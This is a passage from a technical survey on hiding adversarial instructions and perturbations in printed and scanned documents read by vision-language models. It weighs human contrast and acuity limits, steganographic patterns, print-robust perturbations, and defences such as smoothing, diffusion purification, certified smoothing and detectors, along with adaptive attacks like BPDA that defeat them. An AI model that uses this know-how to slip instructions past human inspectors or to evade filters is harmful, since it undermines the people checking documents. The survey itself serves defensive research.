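| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 23 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 0 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 0 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 0 | 23 |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 60% for real settings, which doesn't match the 100% in this table. Most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/26, so each probably represents about 26 pictures, but the differences between goals are large enough to matter even with so few. Gemini 3 Flash never missed a hazard, but it described a person negatively in 92% of cases when the printed text told it to. A model that usually resists one instruction may therefore still follow another.

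### The missing trial

No published trial appears to show a vision-language model following an instruction on a printed page that a person had examined without noticing it.

The closest candidate is fluorescent ink, which is invisible in normal light and appears under ultraviolet. Li and colleagues used it in one variant of their study. They state that people wearing the glasses don't notice such text while the models still read it, but their main results don't give a separate success rate for fluorescent text or a count of people who missed it. They also describe the instructions in the study as still fairly noticeable. A camera can record the ink only when it glows, and a person looking at the same spot can then see it too. A scanner's lamp might make the ink glow under the closed lid, where nobody would see it, but they didn't test a scanner.

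None of the other trials showed a vision-language model following a hidden instruction from a printed page. Xu and colleagues made small changes that survived printing, but these only caused a classifier to make mistakes. Song and Shmatikov made an OCR program read a printed word as one they had chosen, but the noise they added was visible, and they didn't test a vision-language model. Ling and colleagues got vision-language models to follow printed instructions, but anyone could read the text.

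This gap is weak evidence that the attack is impossible, because few researchers seem to have tried it. Han and colleagues, whose altered watermarks stopped Qwen from reading pages on screen, could have tested printed copies. Their changes typically measured 31 or 51 brightness steps, or about four or six dots per halftone cell, so halftoning alone wouldn't remove them. Resizing might, since it sharply reduced their success rate on Qwen even without printing.

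### Hidden data that survives on paper

Paper can carry information that most people overlook. Many colour laser printers cover each page with a repeating grid of yellow dots that encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and people normally need magnification or blue light to see them. In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worked out the code that one series of Xerox printers used.

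The printer adds these dots itself, so the author of a document can't use them to send a message. They would also have little effect on a model that receives a shrunken page. When an A4 page is shrunk to 1,024 pixels high, each pixel covers a square 0.29 millimetres wide, and a tracking dot fills less than a tenth of it.

Researchers have also designed patterns that can carry any short message. *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) trains two neural networks together. The first adds a faint pattern to a photograph to encode 100 bits, and the second recovers the bits from a picture of the printed photograph. During training, the encoded image is distorted much as a printer and camera would distort it before the second network reads it, so the networks learn patterns that survive. After error correction, 56 bits remain for the message, enough for a short code that leads to a web address.

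*Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) argues that these simulated distortions are too simple and may not cover real lighting and shadows. Its method simulates the scene in three dimensions and did better than StegaStamp in many physical settings.

Shatford and Rusinkiewicz at Princeton put the pattern on a transparent sticker instead of printing the whole picture (*Sticking Information in Plain Sight*). They placed stickers about five centimetres wide on 34 surfaces and took 84 photographs. On average, their decoder read 93.1% of the 100 bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

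An accuracy of 93.1% can be too low to recover the hidden message. One suggested code has 56 message bits and can correct up to five errors, but 93.1% accuracy means about seven wrong bits, and the median of 94% means six. With that code, the message could not have been recovered from perhaps half of the photographs. The other suggested code carries 48 bits and can correct more errors, provided that they are spread evenly.

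Shatford and Rusinkiewicz also measured the trade-off between hiding a pattern and reading it back. The next table compares four versions of their system on simulated images with added blur, noise and other distortions. The visibility score is a software estimate of how different the image looks with the sticker on it, so lower is better. The share of correct bits is calculated only from the stickers that the software found.

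| Version | Visibility score | Stickers found | Bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.063 | 97.2% | 89.2% |
| Trained to favour accuracy | 0.110 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Trained to favour low visibility | 0.029 | 89.7% | 81.9% |
| Trained without added noise | 0.013 | 46.5% | 90.2% |

The last version is the hardest to see, but the software missed more than half of its stickers in distorted images. Shatford and Rusinkiewicz report that it works very well in good light. Even the standard stickers are "not completely invisible", and are easier to see on real surfaces than in simulation. They stand out most on smooth or uniformly pale backgrounds, such as most of a typed letter.

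StegaStamp and the Princeton system work because the encoder that writes the pattern and the decoder that reads it were trained together. An ordinary vision-language model has no such decoder, and even if it had one, a 100-bit message would hold only about 12 characters.

An attacker could use the same training method with a fixed vision-language model in place of the decoder, but that would be the same attack as optimising over many distortions. The attacker would also lose the main advantage of these systems, which is that the decoder is trained to detect whatever the printer preserves, because the clerk's model has already been trained to recognise words and objects.

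### What can stay on the page

Whether an attack can reach the clerk's model from paper depends first on which part of the file carries it. Printing drops a PDF's stored text and any metadata, which is information kept alongside the page, such as a title or description. An image's transparency layer sets how much of the background shows through each part, so a program that ignores the layer can show a different image from one that applies it. Printing leaves only one of those versions on the page. White text on white paper leaves no ink, but white text on a dark panel prints as bare paper and stays readable.

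| Carrier | After printing and scanning |
|---|---|
| Metadata, stored text, transparency layers | Gone |
| White text on white | Gone |
| Text that appears only when software shrinks the file | Unlikely to survive |
| Fine perturbation made for the screen | Often destroyed, especially at small budgets |
| Perturbation prepared for printing | Can survive, as shown with image classifiers |
| Faint lettering | May survive if it is large and dark enough |
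| Data patterns such as StegaStamp | Can survive, but need their own decoder |
| Ordinary readable text | Survives |

The printer limits how small faint lettering can be. The 600-dot printer produces a grey 20 steps darker than white paper by placing two or three dots in each cell, which is 0.24 millimetres wide. The strokes of 10-point type are roughly 0.3 millimetres wide, little more than one cell, so a pale letter breaks up into scattered dots. Larger letters keep their shape because each stroke covers several cells, but they take up more of the page. A finer printer would allow smaller faint letters, though the scanner could still turn the pale grey white.

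Tiny dark lettering avoids the problem with grey but loses detail when software shrinks the page. On a page 1,024 pixels high, 10-point type is about 12 pixels tall and 2-point type is less than 3. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on nearly all of Cisco's requests even in 6-pixel letters. If a service sent the model the full scan at 300 dots per inch, the 2-point type would be about 8 pixels tall.

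Scanning can also put stored text back into a document. Many office scanners run OCR on the new image and save the result in a searchable PDF. This doesn't restore text that the sender hid in the original file. The new text contains whatever the OCR program read, including any errors caused by marks on the paper. If a service extracts this text instead of giving the model the page image, the model receives those errors as typed words.

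## What people can and cannot see on a page

Faint lettering and perturbations designed for print can both survive printing and scanning. Whether a human inspector can see them depends mainly on how much they differ in brightness from their surroundings and how fine their pattern is.

### Contrast and fine detail

Vision researchers measure both with light and dark stripes. One light stripe and the dark stripe beside it make a cycle, and a pattern's *spatial frequency* is the number of cycles in each degree of the viewer's field of view. Low frequencies carry coarse shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. If L is the amount of light from each part of the pattern, its contrast is

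$$C = \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}+L_{\min}}$$

The threshold is the lowest contrast at which a person can detect the stripes. *Contrast sensitivity* is one divided by the threshold, as *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* explains. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, usually at 2 to 6 cycles per degree, according to *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function*. In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss*, the average sensitivity of 15 people with normal sight peaked at about 155, a threshold of about 0.65% contrast.

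Acuity limits how fine a pattern can be before a person sees an even grey. At a reading distance of 40 cm, one degree covers about 7 mm of the page, and at 300 dots per inch that is about 82 pixels:

$$2 \times 400\ \text{mm} \times \tan 0.5^\circ \approx 7.0\ \text{mm} \qquad\qquad 7.0 \times \frac{300}{25.4} \approx 82$$

The finest pattern that such a page can hold, alternating light and dark pixels, therefore has 41 cycles per degree. 20/20 vision, the usual standard for normal sight, resolves 60 pixels per degree, or 30 cycles. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, found a higher limit by moving a screen toward and away from 18 people. The limit averaged 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, and some individuals reached 120. The average participant in that study could therefore just make out the alternating pixels, which someone with 20/20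 vision would miss.

Those patterns had high contrast, and the limit is much lower for faint ones. Ashraf and colleagues use a model in which the logarithm of sensitivity falls in a straight line as frequency rises. A line from the peak sensitivity of 155 to a sensitivity of 1 at their average limit of 47 cycles per degree gives a limit of about 16 cycles per degree for a contrast of 3%, at which each stripe would be between two and three pixels wide. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different methods.

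Noise that changes from pixel to pixel at 3% contrast is therefore too fine for nearly anyone to see at 40 cm. Stripes one millimetre wide with the same contrast are easy to see at that distance because they have about 3.5 cycles per degree, which is close to the peak of sensitivity.

An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 gets a contrast of roughly 3% on white paper. Lowering alternate stripes from 255 to 247 produces a contrast of about 3.5% on a typical screen. On a 600-dpi office printer, one extra dot of toner in each halftone cell produces about 2.5%.

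### The conflict between hiding and surviving

An attacker can best hide a change from the clerk by making its pattern as fine as possible, but printing and resizing remove fine patterns first.

The office printer's halftone cells are 0.24 mm wide, so about 29 fit into a degree at 40 cm. The finest grey pattern it can print alternates light and dark cells, at about 15 cycles per degree. If software then shrinks the A4 page to 1,024 pixels high, each pixel covers 0.29 mm and the limit drops to 12 cycles. People can still see a contrast of 3% at an estimated 16 cycles, which is finer than either limit, so any pattern at that contrast that reaches the model is coarse enough for the clerk to see.

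The attacker has some ways around this. A very faint pattern spread over a large area can be invisible to people even if it is coarse. On white paper, the pattern would have to darken the page by no more than about three brightness steps out of 255. That takes a finer printer, and the scanner may still turn the pale grey white. A service that gives its model the full scan, instead of shrinking it, also preserves finer detail.

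Colour can also hide instructions from people. Ashraf and colleagues found that people can resolve yellow-violet patterns only up to 53 pixels per degree, which helps explain why they overlook the yellow tracking dots of laser printers. But JPEG files usually store colour at half the resolution of brightness, and a greyscale scan discards colour.

A clerk reading the top of a letter sees almost no fine detail at the bottom, so even a visible mark can go unnoticed if the clerk never looks straight at it. The resolution limit for black-and-white patterns fell by a factor of 2.3 when the pattern was 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, which is about 7 cm on a page held at 40 cm. At 20 degrees, or about 15 cm, the typical participant could resolve only 22 pixels per degree.

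### Why a pixel budget doesn't measure visibility

Papers on adversarial perturbations often call a change imperceptible because no pixel changes by more than 8/255 or 16/255, but that limit does not measure the pattern the changes form. The table compares three patterns on white paper that each darken some pixels by 8 steps.

| Pattern | Cycles per degree at 40 cm | Likely visibility |
|---|---|---|
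| Every other pixel | 41 | Too fine to see |
| Stripes 1 mm wide | 3.5 | Visible |
| Slow fade across the width of the page | About 0.02 | Hard to see |

A small change in pixel value can also look larger in a dark region than in a bright one. A change of 8 steps is 4% of a pixel value of 200, but 20% of a value of 40. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, noticed that some of their perturbations concentrated on dark regions.

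Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested visibility more directly in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They added a perturbation to one copy of a photograph and a mirrored version of the same perturbation to another, so the changes were equally large. People perceived more distortion in the copy with the unmirrored perturbation. Only that perturbation lined up with the contents of the photograph. A perturbation budget can't capture this difference, because both copies have the same budget.

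### Do perturbations affect people?

A perturbation could influence people who don't notice it. If perturbations affected people and models in the same way, the clerk and the model might at least make the same mistake. Four studies have tested for this shared effect, using different tasks.

#### A glimpse of a cat

Elsayed and colleagues showed photographs to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed immediately by high-contrast random patterns. Participants had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The researchers computed the perturbations using ten image classifiers, after adding a stage that blurred each picture roughly as the eye does. They limited the perturbations to 32 steps, a size chosen to be noticeable on the screen.

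A control condition added the same perturbation to the photograph upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but removed nearly all of its effect on classifiers. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane, and they chose the attacker's answer more often than chance would predict. The perturbations therefore did more than make the pictures harder to see.

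The effect was small. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and group sizes, so it probably uses the same data. The computed perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points, an effect size of 0.66 standard deviations.

Elsayed and colleagues state that the perturbations generally didn't change people's answers when viewing time was unlimited. That is broadly right, but Veerabadran and colleagues found a slight effect when 50 people took as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs. Errors rose from 8.9% with the flipped perturbation to 13.5% with the computed one. They concede that the noise may have covered important parts of some animals.

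#### Guessing what the machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess a perturbation's effect on a machine, rather than whether it fools people. They ran eight experiments online, with 200 people in most of them, and set no time limit. In the first, people saw a meaningless pattern that a classifier had confidently labelled as an object, and chose between the classifier's label and a random one. They picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

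For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of people who did better than chance, which was usually between 80% and 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. In one task with 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who matched the classifier twice counted as agreeing with it. About 45% of blindfolded people would also have met this standard. The table gives Dujmović and colleagues' reanalysis of the original data, in percent.

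| Images and number of choices | Average agreement with the classifier | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless patterns, 2 labels | 74.2 | 50.0 |
| Meaningless patterns, 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 digits | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with an altered corner, 2 labels | 73.5 | 50.0 |
| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 59.6 | 50.0 |

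The result for digits matters most for documents. Participants knew that a machine had misread each digit, and many of the changes were easy to see, but they named the digit it had reported only 16% of the time. A clerk who noticed something odd about a number on an invoice would probably have little idea what the model had read instead.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people had been ruling out implausible labels. They chose wrong labels that named objects sharing a colour or shape with each picture, such as "table lamp" for an orange curve that the classifier called a volcano. Agreement with the classifier fell to 28.5%, from 49.8% when the wrong labels were random. Guessing would give 25%. The classifier had been more than 99% confident with a thousand labels to choose from. Together with their reanalysis, this experiment is convincing evidence that people mostly used superficial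 resemblance.

The two teams also disagree about why people fail. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda picture, and suggest that the eye's limited acuity and contrast sensitivity may be why. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity can't be the main explanation, because many attacks use features that people can see but ignore, such as an object's colour or pose. Both explanations can apply to a page, since the clerk may be unable to see fine noise, and may see a mottled watermark but give it no meaning.

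Zhou and Firestone also conjecture that if an attack is visible, survives changes in viewing conditions and works on many capable models, its images will look to people like the target. This would help inspectors, because a printed attack on an unknown model would need all of these properties. However, Dujmović and colleagues tested people on 20 images that had fooled at least nine of ten classifiers. When the other labels were also plausible, people chose the classifiers' label less often than chance. This counts against the conjecture, although the classifiers were older and much less capable than current vision-language models.

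#### A slight bias with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes, with budgets of 2 to 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they wanted. In each of three online experiments, almost 400 people compared two versions of the same photograph that differed only in their perturbations. In one, they might see two pictures of an omelette and be asked which looked more like a cat.

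In all three experiments, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the perturbation favoured. The effect grew with the budget but was measurable even at 2 steps, where effect sizes were 0.18 to 0.20 standard deviations. In the experiment with questions like the one about omelettes, people picked the favoured version 52% of the time at that budget. A classifier that the researchers hadn't used to compute the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time.

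The large samples and several controls make it likely that the bias is real. But the participants had to make a choice that the photographs didn't determine. When they only had to say what a picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps. A perturbation can thus push a model to a wrong answer while giving a person at most a faint preference. That preference is detectable only in an average over hundreds of people, so the clerk can't use it as a warning.

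### Reading past marks that anyone can see

A reader can also see a change clearly and treat it as unimportant. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) added accents and similar small marks to English sentences. They tried many combinations to find the most damaging positions, without access to the models' weights. With at most five marks per sentence, the accuracy of a system that recognised the text and then judged whether it was abusive fell from 87.6% to 31.8%.

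The researchers then surveyed people online and kept 194 responses. Participants retyped sentences without the added marks, and between 93.3% and 97.9% of them got each reported sentence right. Most errors were similar words, such as "tube" for "tub". Participants also judged whether 12 altered sentences were abusive, and between 80.4% and 99.5% answered correctly for each sentence.

The survey is good evidence that people can understand the altered text. Like the legibility ratings for Han and colleagues' watermarks, it doesn't measure whether the text would make people suspicious. The instructions told participants to leave out the marks, so they all knew about them. A clerk would probably find a letter full of misplaced accents strange.

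Boucher and colleagues suggest that a legal team could print text with added accents in the documents it has to disclose, so that the other side's software couldn't search them properly. They didn't test this on printed pages. Their main defence is to delete the accents from the stored text before software turns it into an image, which wouldn't work on a scanned page.

#### Two messages in the same letters

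*Decoy Font*, which the type company Mixfont released in July 2026, makes people and models read different words in the same picture. Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI* describes an example in which people mainly see "sleep early". GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 both read the picture as "binge shows".

The font overlays two letters, one drawn in thin, crisp outlines (mostly high spatial frequencies) and the other as a dark, blurry shape (low frequencies). Designers call such a picture a hybrid image. The best-known example looks like Albert Einstein up close and Marilyn Monroe from far away.

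Which of the two messages a person reads depends on viewing distance. Suppose the outlines are 0.3 mm thick and the blurry letters are 2 cm tall. At 40 cm, an outline covers about 2.6 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), more than the one minute that a person with 20/20 vision can resolve. At three metres, it covers only a third of a minute and disappears, while the blurry letters are still 23 minutes tall. Squinting has a similar effect to moving away.

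Mixfont's founder, Eric Lu, thinks the models answer as they do because they read the pixels of an image close up. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by blurring or shrinking the picture until the outlines vanish and checking whether the models then report the other message. The evidence so far consists of selected screenshots, and Lu thinks models may soon read the font easily.

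A careful reader can see both messages in Decoy Font by changing their focus or distance. Its dark outlines would be much easier to print and scan than a faint perturbation, but people would easily notice the strange lettering in an ordinary letter.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

Reading a letter, noticing a mark on it and recognising that mark as tampering are separate tasks. The 15 people who reviewed software setup guides could read every word but missed the malicious step. An office that relies on inspection needs the clerk to recognise tampering and to keep looking for it even though nearly every letter is genuine.

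People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs missed it far more often when it seldom appeared. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in later laboratory work, untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in one image in ten or fewer. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity alone can't explain the radiologists' and screeners' misses, since real tumours and weapons can also be hard to recognise.

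*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that other researchers have found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Both groups look for very rare targets. For example, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets by analysing millions of searches. The searchers were playing a game in which they had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

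Suppose an office receives 100,000 letters a year, and ten of them carry a hidden change. If its clerks matched the players' detection rate for the rarest items, they would catch about three of the ten. If they also flagged one in every 200 genuine letters, they would raise about 500 false alarms.

The real figures could be better or worse. A letter is far less cluttered than a suitcase, which makes an odd mark easier to find. But the players knew which items to look for, and most clerks have never seen an adversarial perturbation.

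The obvious remedies have done little in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that one team tried, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms.

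*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports more success from scattering test images through the task, again with feedback. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target that appeared most often in those images. An office that added test pages with faint lettering to the pile might therefore train its clerks to find faint lettering but not altered watermarks.

People can miss a visible target because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of images. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If the same is true of clerks, sharper eyesight or a clearer scan would prevent only some of their misses.

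### Magnifiers, contrast and an original to compare

None of these perception or search studies asked people to find adversarially altered pages among printed ones. The effect of an inspector's tools can still be estimated from the size and contrast of the changes.

A magnifier makes a pattern look coarser. At four times magnification, 82 pixels per degree of visual angle become about 21, and a pattern of alternating pixels drops from 41 cycles per degree to about 10. People can see a contrast of 3% at that frequency. But the magnifier also reveals toner dots and paper fibres, so the inspector has to know what ordinary print looks like up close.

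Software can raise the contrast of a scan. Stretching the brightness values between 235 and 255 to fill the full range of 0 to 255 multiplies every difference by almost 13, so a change of 8 steps on white paper becomes about 100. Stains, paper texture and scanner noise become stronger by the same factor. Inspectors should enhance the file that the model will receive, because the scanner may have removed marks visible on the paper or added new ones.

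Enlarging or darkening faint lettering makes it readable, but neither shows an inspector what effect a mark has. A computed perturbation needn't contain letters, so an inspector can conclude at most that the page has a texture it shouldn't have.

An inspector who has the original can solve part of this problem by aligning scans of the two pages and subtracting one from the other. This leaves the differences between them, including any that nobody would have noticed on either page. The scans must be aligned precisely, and two printouts of the same file differ slightly in their dots and paper fibres, so very faint changes could still be lost. A clerk who receives a letter from a stranger usually has no original to compare it with.

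## Tests of image filters, detectors and hardened models

Software can look for changes that a clerk misses, or damage them before the model reads the page. Most of the defences below at least partly stop ordinary attacks. An *adaptive attack*, which someone designs with knowledge of the defence, is harder to stop.

### Why early defences failed

Attackers usually find a perturbation by following gradients, as in projected gradient descent. A defence can block this search without making the model safer. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A tiny change to a value usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the search stalls. Images that fool the model may still exist, but this search can't find them.

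Zhang and colleagues, who used perturbed photographs to mislead commercial models, describe how often researchers have judged a defence safe because the search for a successful attack stalled. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which give an attacker no useful guidance on how to change an image, and the three researchers got around all seven. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that attackers could evade ten detection methods, and in 2020 another team broke 13 newer defences.

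One way around a filter g is to run it normally but compute the slopes as if it had left the image alone:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here f measures how close the model's answer is to the attacker's goal. Researchers call this *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. Xu and colleagues used much the same shortcut when they put a real printer in the loop. If a defence makes random changes, the attacker can average over many of them with expectation over transformation, the method also used to prepare an image for printing.

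### Smoothing, compressing and shifting

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) compared filters on three open models. One test used TextVQA, the collection of questions about text in photographs. The attacker had full access to the model but didn't know about the filter, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for clean photographs, then for photographs altered at a budget of 4/255.

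| Filter | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 / 10.9 | 71.1 / 4.4 | 76.5 / 18.3 |
| Rounding pixel values | 48.0 / 16.3 | 70.4 / 11.5 | 76.4 / 25.1 |
| Smoothing (total variation) | 46.3 / 33.6 | 68.4 / 50.3 | 75.7 / 52.9 |
| Frequency compression | 35.7 / 29.0 | 54.9 / 45.0 | 69.3 / 47.0 |
| Random mix of edits | 44.5 / 23.3 | 65.7 / 32.7 | 74.8 / 40.7 |
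| SmoothShift | 45.8 / 42.4 | 66.9 / 56.2 | 74.9 / 67.2 |

Rounding helped least, and at a budget of 16/255 it didn't help LLaVA at all. Compression was more effective but removed detail the models needed to read text. It lowered Qwen's score by 16 percentage points on clean photographs with text and by 2 points on general questions. A filter that seems harmless on ordinary photographs may therefore be unsuitable for documents.

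SmoothShift, the researchers' own method, first evens out small differences between neighbouring pixels, then shifts, rotates or rescales the picture by a small random amount. The second step accounts for most of the benefit. On LLaVA under attack, smoothing alone gave 29.2% correct answers, the second step alone gave 40.4%, and both together gave 42.4%.

A small shift works because the vision encoder cuts the image into patches. In one example, shifting an attacked image by three pixels restored LLaVA's correct answer, but shifting it by 14 pixels, the width of one patch, did not. Shifting by exactly one patch moves the contents of each patch intact into the next, so the perturbation still lines up with the encoder's weights, while a three-pixel shift breaks this alignment. Chen and colleagues also found that shifts of one or two patch widths gave much less protection on all three models.

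Scanning has a similar effect by accident, because nobody places a sheet in exactly the same position twice. An office that scans its letters therefore probably gets some protection against perturbations computed for a particular file. The protection is weaker against an attacker who has prepared the page for printing, because that preparation already allows for shifts and blur. Printing also leads attackers to make larger changes, and SmoothShift's result on LLaVA fell to 34.3% at a perturbation size of 16/255 and 24.2% at 32/255.

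Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. It computed gradients through the filter and averaged them over the filter's random settings. The attack partly defeated SmoothShift, and accuracy generally fell further as it averaged over more settings, but LLaVA still did better than with no defence. The figures in the table all come from attacks that ignored the filters, so they measure only how well each filter resists an attacker who hasn't prepared for it.

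Adding random noise is even simpler. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that noise raised an ordinary LLaVA model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of hardened models, even when the attack averaged over noisy copies. Noise moved the embedding of an attacked image back toward that of the clean one, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. But Malik and colleagues concede that noise doesn't protect against an adaptive attacker with full access. Noise also failed against the positive slant in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*.

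### Redrawing the image

Software can also clean a suspicious image. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to the image and then reconstructs it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough for the reconstruction to keep the details of the original.

DiffPure adds a fixed amount of noise to an image. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) proposes a method, DiffCAP, that adds noise in small steps and stops when the image's embeddings before and after a step have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96.

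The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. The caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The JPEG method adjusts its compression through training.

| Defence | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| Trained JPEG compression | 34.6% | 21.1% | 113.3 | 77.2 |
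| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% | 106.5 | 105.0 |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% | 120.4 | 116.9 |

(LLaVA's score on clean text differs from the one in the earlier table because the two teams tested it differently, so the figures are comparable only within a table.)

For captions, redrawing removes nearly all of the damage and does little or no harm itself. For text, it makes the model lose between a quarter and almost half of its correct answers, even when nobody has attacked the image. An office would have to accept this loss of accuracy on every genuine letter to protect itself against a very rare altered one. A redrawn digit could also come out sharp but wrong, which would be harder to notice than a blurred one. The tests don't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

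DiffCAP also worked against perturbations computed on a public CLIP encoder and transferred to MiniGPT-4. The researchers scored how closely MiniGPT-4's answer matched the caption the attacker wanted. The average score was 0.730 without a defence, 0.465 with DiffCAP and 0.419 for clean images. This is encouraging for closed models, which attackers can reach only by transfer. However, Zhang and colleagues report that their transferred perturbations survive common kinds of image damage. A screenshot of one perturbed image still misled reverse image search.

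The adaptive tests of DiffCAP are less convincing than they look. BPDA, which took account of the defence, was a weaker attack than one that ignored it until the researchers also averaged over DiffCAP's random noise. At 8/255, LLaVA with DiffCAP answered 25.1% of text questions correctly on clean images, 22.7% under the attack that ignored the defence, 24.3% under BPDA, and 21.7% under BPDA with averaging.

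Averaging should strengthen an attack on a random defence, but in tests on two models and four image collections, it weakened the attack in four of eight cases. Chance may explain some of these results, since each test used 500 images, but the pattern suggests that a better attack was possible. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* credits DiffCAP's resistance partly to the difficulty of approximating its gradients, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned against relying on.

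### What a mathematical guarantee covers

One family of defences comes with a proof. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the model about each copy and returns the most common answer. No perturbation smaller than the certified radius R can then change the winner. The formula is the one that Wang and colleagues used for images with noise of strength σ, here with p₁ for the probability of the winning answer and p₂ for that of the runner-up:

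$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

The proof holds for every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The difficulty is that R is much smaller than the L2 norm of even a slight change to every pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and noise with a strength of 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, R is about 0.58 if the winning answer has a probability of 99% and the runner-up 1%. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 12.2. The same change to an A4 page scanned in colour at 300 dots per inch has a norm of 160, because the page has about 26 million values.

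Stronger noise would increase R, but to reach 160 with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 69 times the whole brightness range, which would make any text unreadable.

Even a perfect model couldn't have a guarantee with a radius of 160 and still read the page correctly. Changing a printed 3 to an 8 in 10-point type means blackening perhaps 70 pixels at this resolution, a change with an L2 norm of about 14.5. The guarantee would therefore require the model to give the same answer for both pages. The L2 norm combines all the changes on the page, so a faint texture across the whole page has a much larger norm than one altered digit.

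Free-form answers are another problem because the proof assumes a fixed list of possible answers, such as "approve" and "reject". If a model summarises a thousand noisy copies of a letter, its summaries will probably be worded in many different ways, and no wording may have a clear majority. An office could restrict the model to a few answers or compare only a particular field, such as the total, but the guarantee would then cover nothing else in the summary.

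DiffCAP's theorem rearranges the same formula to give the amount of noise needed for a perturbation of known size. It also applies only below a certain noise level. With the researchers' settings and the same 99% and 1%, it covers perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 0.75. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 2/255 produces a norm of 3.0, so the theorem doesn't explain DiffCAP's success in the experiments.

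### A detector and its false alarms

Software can flag an image for a person to check instead of repairing it. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores to do this.

The first score uses a Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns of different frequencies. It combines the ratio of fine detail to coarse detail with a measure of how evenly the image's content is spread over the frequencies. The second score requires access to the model's vision encoder. The software makes 50 copies of the image with random parts masked out, and calculates how far their combined embedding lies from the embedding of the unmasked image. It then compares this difference with the average difference for 32 images known to be malicious. The final score is

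$$S = \alpha\,S_{\text{Fourier}} + (1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{embedding}}$$

with α set to 0.2 for hidden instructions and 0.1 for jailbreaks.

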